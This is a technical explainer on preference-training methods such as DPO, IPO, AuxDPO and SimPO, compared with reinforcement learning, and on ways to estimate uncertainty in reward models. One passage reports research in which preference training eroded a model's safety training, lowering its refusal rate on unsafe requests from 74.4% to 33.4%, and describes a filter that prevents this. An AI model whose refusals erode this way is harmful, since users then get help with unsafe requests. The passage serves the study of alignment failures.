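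The global limit is enormous for a language model. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the reference policy must give at least one of them a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less. A policy that always gave that answer would make it at least 10⁴⁷⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. By contrast, if scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the exact optimum of reinforcement learning makes no answer more than 7.4 times as likely. DPO's bound is therefore useless in practice, but this does not mean that DPO performs badly.

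Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs global coverage, using an example in which the reference policy gives only two of three possible answers. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for those two are each too low by 0.1. With β = 1, this leaves 9.5% of the probability for the third answer. The average error is small, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite because that policy never gives the third answer.

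*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example with three possible answers. The reference policy gives the first and second answers half the time each and never gives the third, and the only comparison favours the first over the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability. A policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore fits as well as one that always gives the first. Reinforcement learning rules out the third answer because the reference policy never gives it. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy reinforcement learning can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss can't be reached by reinforcement learning.

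Both examples require the reference model to give an answer a probability of exactly zero, which language models do not do. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the comparison data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some of the missing answers, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

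The repair that Song and colleagues propose, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh answers from the current model. Nobody has to judge these answers, and there is no reward model. The researchers trained two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
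| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fresh answers had no labels, so they added no information about people's preferences, and the improvement must come from the penalty. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. On summaries, HyPO still won less often than PPO had in earlier work with a similar set-up.

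### Unanimous choices and IPO

When all ten people prefer B to A, the margin that minimises DPO's loss is infinite for every value of β, so the KL penalty no longer determines where training would end. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the same problem for nearly unanimous preferences.

A reward model's estimate would also grow without limit, but developers can restrain the reward model separately. With the penalty of ½d² used earlier, the estimated difference is 1.63. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of B against A by 5.1 if β = 1 and by 1.5 if β = 4. DPO has no separate reward model to restrain. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and proposed *identity preference optimisation* (IPO) as the solution.

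IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with an answer's chance of beating a random answer from some fixed policy. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the policy that maximises this new reward minus the KL penalty again has a closed form, so the same rearrangement as in DPO gives a loss that needs no reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

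This squared error pulls the gap between the two log ratios towards 1/(2β) and penalises going past it. If a share p of people choose B over A, the best gap is (p − ½)/β. For DPO it is log(p/(1 − p))/β. With β = 1, the gaps are:

| Share choosing B | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

A win probability is at most 1, so IPO's reward has a much narrower range and the same β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. In the running example, with the reference policy supplying the opposing answers, IPO's optimum at β = 1 still gives the vague answer A 43% of the time. At β = 0.2 it gives A 17% of the time, B 30% and C 52%, which is almost the same as DPO's optimum at β = 1.

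The fixed target can also be too small to correct the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that when the reference policy ranks a pair wrongly, IPO corrects the ranking only if the target exceeds the reference policy's gap between the two responses. In the example, the reference policy makes A 2.5 times as likely as C. Even if everyone prefers C, IPO at β = 1 still leaves A 1.5 times as likely as C.

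*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's result also depends on which answers people compared. The win probabilities of C and B differ by 0.150 if every opponent is A, and by 0.231 if every opponent is C. DPO's exact optimum does not change in this way as long as the four conditions hold. IPO does not help with missing comparisons either, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the ratio between two answers. Song and colleagues prove that IPO needs global coverage, as DPO does.

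The evidence for IPO is mixed. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports an artificial bandit experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. Gopalan and colleagues later compared the two methods on language models. After training on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.7% of questions on the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark correctly with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. But when they trained and tested smaller Llama and Qwen models on separate parts of *RewardBench 2*, DPO raised accuracy more than IPO.

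### Models that cannot represent the optimum

In the restricted model described earlier, a single number θ raises B and lowers C. Training this model with DPO mostly on comparisons of A with B made it worse. Global coverage held because the reference policy gave each answer a probability of one third. But the guarantee from Song and colleagues also assumes an accurate implicit reward, and no value of θ matched the true rewards.

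Reinforcement learning does not have this problem if the reward is accurate. The original model has a KL penalty of zero, so the policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty must score at least as well as the original on that objective. Because the penalty is never negative, the policy's expected reward must also be at least as high as the original's. If the reward model is inaccurate, this guarantee applies only to the learned reward.

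Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a version of DPO that adds a learnable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the data during training. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. Without a restriction, they could fit the comparisons by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises any combination of them that would change the policy if used as rewards.

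In the restricted model, this means B and C must receive the same extra number. Take β = 5, since the method's guarantee holds only for large β, where the policy moves little. If δ is the extra number for B and C minus the one for A, matching the true rewards requires

$$5\theta+\delta=1,\qquad -5\theta+\delta=2$$

The solution is δ = 1.5 and θ = −0.1. The model then gives C 37% of the time and its expected reward rises from 1 to 1.03, about where reinforcement learning would end. Ordinary DPO, trained mostly on comparisons of A with B, would reach θ = 0.2 and an expected reward of 0.94. AuxDPO still needs some comparisons that include C, but their share of the data no longer determines the result.

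On the MMLU-Pro test, the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback scored 39.3% with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, up from 25.4% before training. With training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO reached 52.0% and DPO 46.6%. The experiments did not include PPO, so they do not test whether AuxDPO reaches the policy that reinforcement learning would find. MMLU-Pro also measures accuracy on exam questions rather than people's preferences.

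### Pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose another condition. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the penalised optimum gives every preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

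The running example with β = 4 breaks this condition. For C and A, the left side is −0.92 and the right side is −0.5, so the optimum still favours A. Yet DPO and reinforcement learning both reach this optimum, given enough comparisons of all three answers and a separate logit for each. Yang and colleagues accept that the optimum of reinforcement learning also ranks such pairs wrongly. Their condition therefore seems to test whether the penalty is too strong to correct the reference policy, rather than whether the two methods agree.

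They also argue that DPO can get stuck on these pairs, because a pair's weight in the gradient can become very small before the model ranks the two answers correctly. For example, if β = 0.1 and the reference policy's log-probabilities differ by 40 in the wrong direction, the margin is already 4 and the weight only 0.018 when the model gives the two answers equal probability.

The proposed fix, constrained preference optimisation, adds a requirement that the policy favour the preferred answer. It reportedly gives better results than existing methods on standard benchmarks. But the constraint changes the aim of training, since it moves the model further from the reference policy than the original objective would. Developers who chose a high β to keep the model close to that policy may not want this.

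*Simple preference optimisation* (SimPO), from 2024, removes the reference policy altogether. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

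Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. In the earlier calculation with four log-probabilities, DPO counted the pair as correctly ranked although the rejected answer was still more likely. If each answer has 100 tokens, SimPO's average log-probability per token is −0.98 for the preferred answer and −0.95 for the rejected one, so it treats the ranking as wrong. Dividing by length also stops long answers from scoring lower simply because they contain more tokens.

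SimPO needs less memory than DPO, but it has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, so how far the policy moves depends on β, γ and how long training lasts. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) compared DPO and SimPO with their own method, MMPO, on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They found that MMPO's results varied less with β than those of DPO or SimPO, and that MMPO better preserved general language abilities. β was also hard to choose from preference data, because the implicit rewards were most accurate on held-out pairs at the smallest value, 0.01, for every model, but this accuracy does not measure how much general ability the model has lost.

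### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Margins can grow while both answers become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the loss improves while the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls. The next table compares the example with four log-probabilities to an invented case of displacement, with β = 0.1 in both.

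| | Ordinary case | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Change in preferred log-probability | +2 | −4 |
| Change in rejected log-probability | −5 | −11 |
| Implicit reward of preferred answer | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Implicit reward of rejected answer | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Margin | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.403 | 0.403 |

In the second case, the preferred answer has become about 55 times less likely than under the reference policy. The loss, margin and accuracy in the training logs look good in both cases. The warning sign is that the average implicit reward for preferred answers falls below zero. The logs do not record which answers gained the lost probability.

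A fall in the probability of a preferred answer is not always harmful. In the running example, the true optimum at β = 0.5 lowers B from 0.3 to 0.163, although people prefer B to A, because C is better than both. Song and colleagues show that DPO can also raise the probability of a better answer that is outside the data. Suppose a model has one adjustable weight for how much an answer explains, and this feature is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. With β = 1, unlimited comparisons of A with B set the weight to 1, and the model reaches the true optimum for all three answers although nobody judged C. This works because the true reward rises with the same feature from B to C. If C were longer but false, the same training would still make it more likely.

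Razin and colleagues found harmful displacement even when they trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo, a 1-billion-parameter model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

The cause is how a model calculates probabilities. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and each token has its own list. The token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. DPO moves the text's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the lists are (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". Subtracting the list for "Never" from the list for "No" gives (−0.5, −1). Moving the text's list by this amount changes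 the logits by −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 85%, 10% and 5%, moving four times as far lowers "No" to 24% and raises "Yes" to 76%.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. IPO does not prevent displacement, which also occurred when they used IPO in their one-token experiments.

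Developers can add a loss term that directly raises the preferred answer's log-probability, as in fine-tuning on demonstrations. Razin and colleagues found it more effective to remove pairs whose answers the model represents too similarly. To score each pair, they sum the model's internal representations over each answer's tokens, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals. However, this filter may also discard useful comparisons between similar answers that differ in one important detail.

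*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) uses separate answers instead of preference pairs, with a value function from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Because KTO doesn't compare answers in pairs, developers can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that many chat products collect, and training cannot improve the loss on a good answer just by making some rejected answer less likely. But ratings of A and B still provide no direct evidence about C.

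### Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO

Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiments comparing the two methods. They also tested *iterative DPO*, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or a program labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs, usually for several rounds. This helps separate the effect of new data from that of the loss. The dialogue and safety tests below used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the programming tests used Code Llama with 34 billion.

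| Test | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness in the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

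On dialogue, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap in score between DPO and PPO, so newly generated and labelled answers seem to account for most of PPO's advantage. In comparisons between PPO and iterative DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28% of the time, and the rest were ties. The remaining gap may come from the loss, but it may also arise because PPO scores new answers at every step, while iterative DPO does so only between rounds.

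The safety results depend heavily on the data. Plain DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time when its reference policy had been trained on unrelated demonstrations. Fine-tuning that policy on safe answers first raised the figure to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. DPO's helpfulness was then 2.46, above PPO's 1.69 in the table, but PPO reached 4.47 when it also started from the policy fine-tuned on safe answers. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe made DPO safer still but reduced its helpfulness to −2.86. Much of the helpfulness gap in the table therefore comes from discarding these comparisons of helpfulness, not from DPO's loss.

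The programming results are better evidence that direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning differ even when DPO trains on fresh data. Test cases labelled the programs, so errors in a reward model cannot explain why iterative DPO did worse than the model it started from. But when the model failed to write any correct program for an introductory problem, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. The model was unlikely to write such solutions itself, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of training on fresh data.

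PPO's results also depend on its tuning. With a small batch size and no normalisation of advantages, PPO reduced the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterative DPO's 34.2%. Normalising advantages, using larger batches and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised the share to 44.4%. Moving the reference policy also loosens the KL penalty, so this version of PPO no longer optimises exactly the objective from which DPO is derived. The experiments show that PPO can do better than DPO on hard problems when carefully tuned, but could do much worse when tuned poorly.

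### What published training recipes use

Xu and colleagues noted in 2024 that the best-known commercial systems, ChatGPT and Claude, used reward models and PPO, while many of the strongest results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. According to Najafi and Fyshe, the public instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM2, a family of small open models described in 2025, had gone through DPO. Najafi and Fyshe therefore trained their own starting models. The Tülu project used DPO for its second version and added reinforcement learning for its third.

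DPO training may still include a reward model. In iterative DPO, the reward model labels new pairs between rounds, so its errors enter the training data even though its scores do not appear in the loss.

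## Estimating how uncertain the learned reward is

Neither DPO nor an ordinary reward model shows how far its estimate of a reward might be from the truth. Researchers can easily calculate this uncertainty from the votes on a single pair of answers, but they have to approximate it for a network with billions of weights. The approximations are least reliable for answers unlike any that people compared, which is where a warning would be most useful.

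### One pair of answers

If nine out of ten raters prefer B to A, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of ln 9, or 2.2. How precisely the votes determine that figure depends on how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side. For n votes the curvature is nσ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which statisticians call the *information*. The standard error, or typical size of the error in the estimate, is one divided by the square root of the information:

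$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat d)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}}$$

Here p̂ is the share of raters who chose B.

| Votes for B | Estimated difference | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2.2 | 1.05 | 0.1 to 4.3 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 2.0 to 2.4 |

The first interval includes the true difference of 1. The other two don't, but if the true difference were 1, votes that lopsided would almost never occur in samples that large.

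With only ten votes, a symmetric interval is rough. A better interval includes every reward difference whose loss is within 1.92 of the minimum, the usual cut-off for 95%. It runs from 0.5 to 5.1. The votes constrain the upper end less than the lower end, because almost everyone chooses B once the difference is large, and an even larger difference would barely change the votes.

For the same reason, votes reveal less about the size of the difference when most people prefer the same answer. A vote provides 0.25 units of information if people are evenly split, 0.20 if the true difference is 1 and 0.105 if it is 2. It therefore takes nearly twice as many votes to measure the difference between C and A as precisely as the difference between B and A.

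If all ten raters choose B, the information falls to zero, and both the estimate and its standard error are finite only with a penalty. In Bayesian terms, the penalty ½d² used earlier is a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing any votes. It assumes that the difference follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This penalty gives a standard error of 0.65, and one a tenth as large gives 1.5. So when votes are few and unanimous, the developer's prior largely determines both the estimate and its uncertainty.

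### From one pair to many

Most pairs have only one vote, so the calculation has to pool evidence from different pairs. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ lists the features of an answer and θ their weights. A comparison then depends only on the difference between the two answers' features, Δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The information becomes a matrix, and a new pair with feature difference Δ has a standard error that follows from it:

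$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}+\lambda I,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta)=\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta}$$

Each comparison adds information only about the features in which its two answers differ. The term λI comes from a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² on the weights.

In the running example, let the first feature be whether an answer mentions scattering and the second whether it explains sunsets. A has features (0, 0), B has (1, 0) and C has (1, 1), and both true weights are 1. Suppose people compare A with B 100 times and B with C ten times, and λ is negligible. The information is then 19.7 about the first weight and 1.97 about the second, which gives these standard errors:

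- 0.23 for B against A
- 0.71 for C against B
- 0.75 for C against A, which nobody compared

Ten direct comparisons of C with A would reduce the last figure to 0.59.

If no comparison had involved sunsets, only λ would limit the second weight. The standard error for C against B would be 1 with λ = 1 and 10 with λ = 0.01, so it would reflect only the developer's choice of λ. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on how strong each preference is, similarly concludes that a language model's reward difference is meaningful only between answers or features connected by similar training comparisons.

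Wu and colleagues prove a related result that does not require linear rewards. With high probability, the sum of the squared errors in the fitted differences over all training pairs is below a limit that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The average error therefore shrinks as comparisons accumulate. But the result applies to pairs like those in the data, and a policy may produce other kinds of answer.

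### Bayesian last layers

For a real reward model, the features are the language model's final internal representation of the prompt and answer. A *Bayesian last layer* treats the weights of the final linear layer as uncertain and everything before that layer as known. It usually relies on a *Laplace approximation*, which finds the best-fitting weights and represents the uncertainty about them with a normal distribution centred on those weights, with covariance matrix H⁻¹. The standard errors in the example came from this method with two features.

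With 2,048 features, H has about 4.2 million entries, which is manageable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) states that scoring an answer requires one pass through the network plus a matrix multiplication whose compute grows with the square of the number of features. A matrix for all the weights of a billion-parameter model would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers restrict the approximation to the last layer or to a small set of added weights.

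The factors p(1 − p) depend on the current estimate, so they need recalculating whenever training changes it. A common shortcut is to replace them all with 1, which lets developers add each new comparison to H without revisiting the old ones. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, follows earlier work in doing this. But the true factors are at most 0.25, so the shortcut understates the standard errors by at least half when λ is negligible. In the example, they fall from 0.23 to 0.10 and from 0.71 to 0.32. These figures can still rank pairs by uncertainty, but they need rescaling before they can be read as standard errors.

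Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, estimate uncertainty about the preference instead of the reward. Their reward model takes a few example comparisons as context for evaluating a new pair of answers. It outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that people prefer the first answer, with a mean μ and a concentration τ that is meant to reflect the amount of evidence. The standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1)), so with a mean of 0.9 it is 0.09 at τ = 10 and 0.03 at τ = 100.

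Judging by the paper's own theorem, τ seems mainly to reflect the number of examples in the prompt, in which case it would be a poor guide to whether the training data included similar answers. With a uniform prior, the loss for a pair is lowest at τ = 2 + N/c, where N is the number of example comparisons and c is a penalty weight. With c = 1, that is 3 for one example and 18 for sixteen, whatever the pair. A network that shares weights between pairs may not reach this optimum exactly.

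### Ensembles

Another way to measure uncertainty is to repeat the fit and see how much the result changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) does this for ratings of whole models, refitting them 200 times on random samples of the recorded wins and losses, with a small penalty on the ratings. If A has only one vote out of ten, a penalty of this kind is needed because 35% of the random samples contain no vote for A, and their estimates would otherwise be infinite.

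Refitting a large reward model 200 times is impractical, so developers train an *ensemble* of a handful of versions and use the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. Training five complete models takes five times as much compute as training one, so the versions often share most of the network. Developers may train several small sets of added weights, known as LoRA adapters, or several output layers, called heads, on one network. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off random parts of the network each time it scores an answer and treats each reduced network as another member of the ensemble.

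These savings can change what the spread measures. Suppose every member trains on the same ten votes between B and A, and only their random starting weights differ. If training converges, they all estimate a difference of 2.2, so their spread is zero, although the standard error is 1.05. These members can disagree about answers whose reward the data don't determine, but they share any error that comes from an unlucky set of votes. Christiano and colleagues avoided this in 2017 by training each of their three predictors on its own random sample of the comparisons.

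Reward models can also disagree because their training is unfinished. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured the disagreement between ten linear heads on one frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, though they describe these as independently trained reward models. Training the first model took 51 hours on four GPUs, and training the ensemble of heads took another 7. On four sets of benchmark questions, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer averaged more than 4.

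The loss for a linear head on fixed features has no separate local minima, so ten heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons would agree wherever those comparisons determine the reward. Banerjee and colleagues trained their heads for only half a pass through the data. Part of the variance they measured therefore probably comes from the random starting weights, and longer training would have removed that part without any new comparisons.

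For the running example, suppose five reward models all score A at 0 and score B and C as follows:

| Reward model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Mean | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Sample variance | 0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

The means match the true rewards, but the models agree more on some rankings than on others. All five rank B above A, while only three rank C above B. Training only one reward model could have produced any of the five, and a policy trained on the fifth would have learned to avoid the best answer.

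Five models are also too few to measure the variance well. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K models as √(2/(K − 1)), if the scores follow a normal distribution. This error is 71% for five models, 47% for ten and 14% for 100. The 95% interval for C's variance runs from 1.3 to 30. The models clearly disagree more about C than about B, but we can't tell how much more.

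### Epistemic neural networks

An *epistemic neural network* takes an extra input, an index, along with the prompt and answer. Changing the index changes the reward, and the spread of rewards over many index values represents the epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is one example, with the index specifying which member to use, but the aim is to represent many alternatives with little more computation than one model needs.

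*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Google DeepMind. A Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters turns each prompt and answer into a list of features. One head, with two hidden layers, computes the ordinary reward estimate from these features. Another 100 heads of the same size supply the alternative estimates. Each is paired with a smaller *prior network*, whose random weights never change. Given an index from 1 to 100, the system adds the output of the corresponding head to that of its prior network. Asghari and colleagues report that the heads and prior networks together add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

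Each new batch of comparisons first updates the Gemma network and the ordinary head. The 100 heads then train on the same comparisons, one by one, while the Gemma network stays frozen.

The prior networks keep the heads' predictions different where there are no data. Suppose answer B's true reward is 1 higher than answer A's, and people have compared the two many times but never judged answer C. If one prior network scores B 0.7 above A, its head learns to add 0.3 to the difference. If another scores B 0.4 below A, its head learns to add 1.4. If the two prior networks score C at 1.2 and −0.9, those scores stay different because no comparison corrects them. In practice, training a head on A and B also changes its score for C somewhat, because the head uses the same weights for all answers.

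The spread is much less noisy with 100 heads than with five. But every head trains on the same votes, so the spread may understate the error from a small or unlucky sample. All the heads and prior networks also use the same features, so two answers that Gemma represents identically get identical scores at every index. Asghari and colleagues use the spread to choose which answers to compare, and they judge the design by the quality of the resulting policies, so their experiments do not show whether the spread is the right size.

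### The choice of zero

The table of five reward models makes A look perfectly certain. That is only because every model scores it at 0. Comparisons determine differences between rewards, so someone has to choose the zero point, and the uncertainty of a single answer depends on that choice. Here are the variances for the same five models with other zero points:

| What each model scores at 0 | A | B | C |
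|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The midpoint of A and B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 3.025 |
| The reference policy's average answer | 0.225 | 0.025 | 2.025 |

C is the most uncertain answer in four of the rows and the only certain one in the third. The evidence is the same in every row, and so is the variance of each difference, which is 0.1 between B and A and 2.5 between C and B.

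Unless training fixes a zero point, each reward model has its own arbitrary constant for every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the median or minimum of an ensemble's scores meaningless. They add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty in its ensembles and warns that researchers often overlook this step. Banerjee and colleagues also measured how much the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers varied across their ten heads. The variance was substantial, so arbitrary constants could not be the only source of disagreement.

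A Bayesian last layer also has a zero point, though it is less obvious. Its standard error for a single answer, √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), measures uncertainty about that answer's reward relative to an imaginary answer whose features are all zero. Suppose a third feature equals 1 for every answer. It cancels in every comparison, so the data provide no information about its weight. With λ = 0.01, one of the values tested in *RewardUQ*, this feature adds 100 to the variance of each answer's reward but nothing to the variance of the difference between two answers' rewards.

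DPO's implicit rewards have a fixed zero point because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1, but this does not make the reward of a single answer more certain. If each of the five models were an implicit reward with β = 1, A's value would range from −2.89 in the first model to −0.17 in the fifth, because a policy that gives more probability to C must give less to A.

It is safest to report the uncertainty of differences in reward between answers. If a method needs one figure per answer, the reference policy's average reward is a sensible baseline, because the figure then measures the uncertainty in the answer's improvement over what the reference policy would typically give. The choice of baseline matters in practice when training lowers an answer's reward in proportion to its uncertainty.

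### Testing the estimates

Nobody can compare an estimated uncertainty with the true error, because the true reward is unknown. Researchers instead check the predicted preferences against held-out choices. A model is *calibrated* if, among pairs for which it predicts a 90% chance, people choose the predicted answer 90% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

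$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share of choices}_m-\text{average prediction}_m\big|$$

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m. If half the predictions are near 60% and come true 58% of the time, and the other half are near 90% and come true 80% of the time, the error is 0.06.

*RewardUQ* adds a test for reward intervals. It uses the lower and upper bounds on each answer's reward to calculate bounds on the probability that people prefer one answer to another, then measures how far the observed choices fall outside those bounds.

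Useless models can pass both tests. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, so a model that always predicts 50% has a calibration error of zero. An interval from 0 to 100% is never wrong. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' reward intervals do not overlap, and combines the results into a ranking score:

$$\mathrm{RS}_{0.2}=\frac{\text{confident and right}}{w+0.2(1-w)}-\frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{(1-w)+0.2\,w}$$

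Both numerators are shares of all pairs, and w is the overall accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of pairs, confidently right on 40% and confidently wrong on 2% scores 0.42.

If we judge confidence by whether intervals overlap, the result again depends on which response is set to zero. With intervals of two standard deviations around the five models' means, setting A to 0 gives B an interval from 0.4 to 1.6, so the prediction that B beats A counts as confident. Setting C to 0 instead makes the intervals for A and B wide enough to overlap, so the same prediction no longer counts as confident, although all five models still rank B above A. Using the variance of the difference between the rewards of A and B would give the same answer in both cases.

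Another check is whether the predictions that a method rates as most certain are more accurate than a random selection. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports this test on three preference datasets. Dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals (whose width comes from errors on held-out data) generally did better than random selection, but the results varied between datasets and measures.

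These tests show whether a method detects unfamiliar answers only if the test set contains some. Eisenstein and colleagues provide better evidence because they tracked the scores of a group of reward models while reinforcement learning changed the policy. The models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Growing disagreement is therefore a warning that the policy's answers are becoming less like those the reward models were trained on.

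### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, a DPO-trained model with 20 dropout patterns, and a Bayesian last layer. It trained them on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. The starting models were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and versions of Qwen 3 already trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs.

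The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. With an ordinary Qwen 3 model, the adapters and the dropout method did better, because they can change the features as well as the final layer.

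This result makes sense because a Bayesian last layer's standard errors assume that the features already capture what people care about, which is more plausible after 26 million comparisons. But the advantage also reflects having much more preference data, so the result does not show that uncertainty estimates can be good without that data.

Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration errors were similar across methods and mostly below 0.1, but the intervals from the ensemble of heads became much less reliable on the ordinary Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies with these estimates, so the method with the best score may not be the most useful in training.

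### Why reward models make the same mistakes

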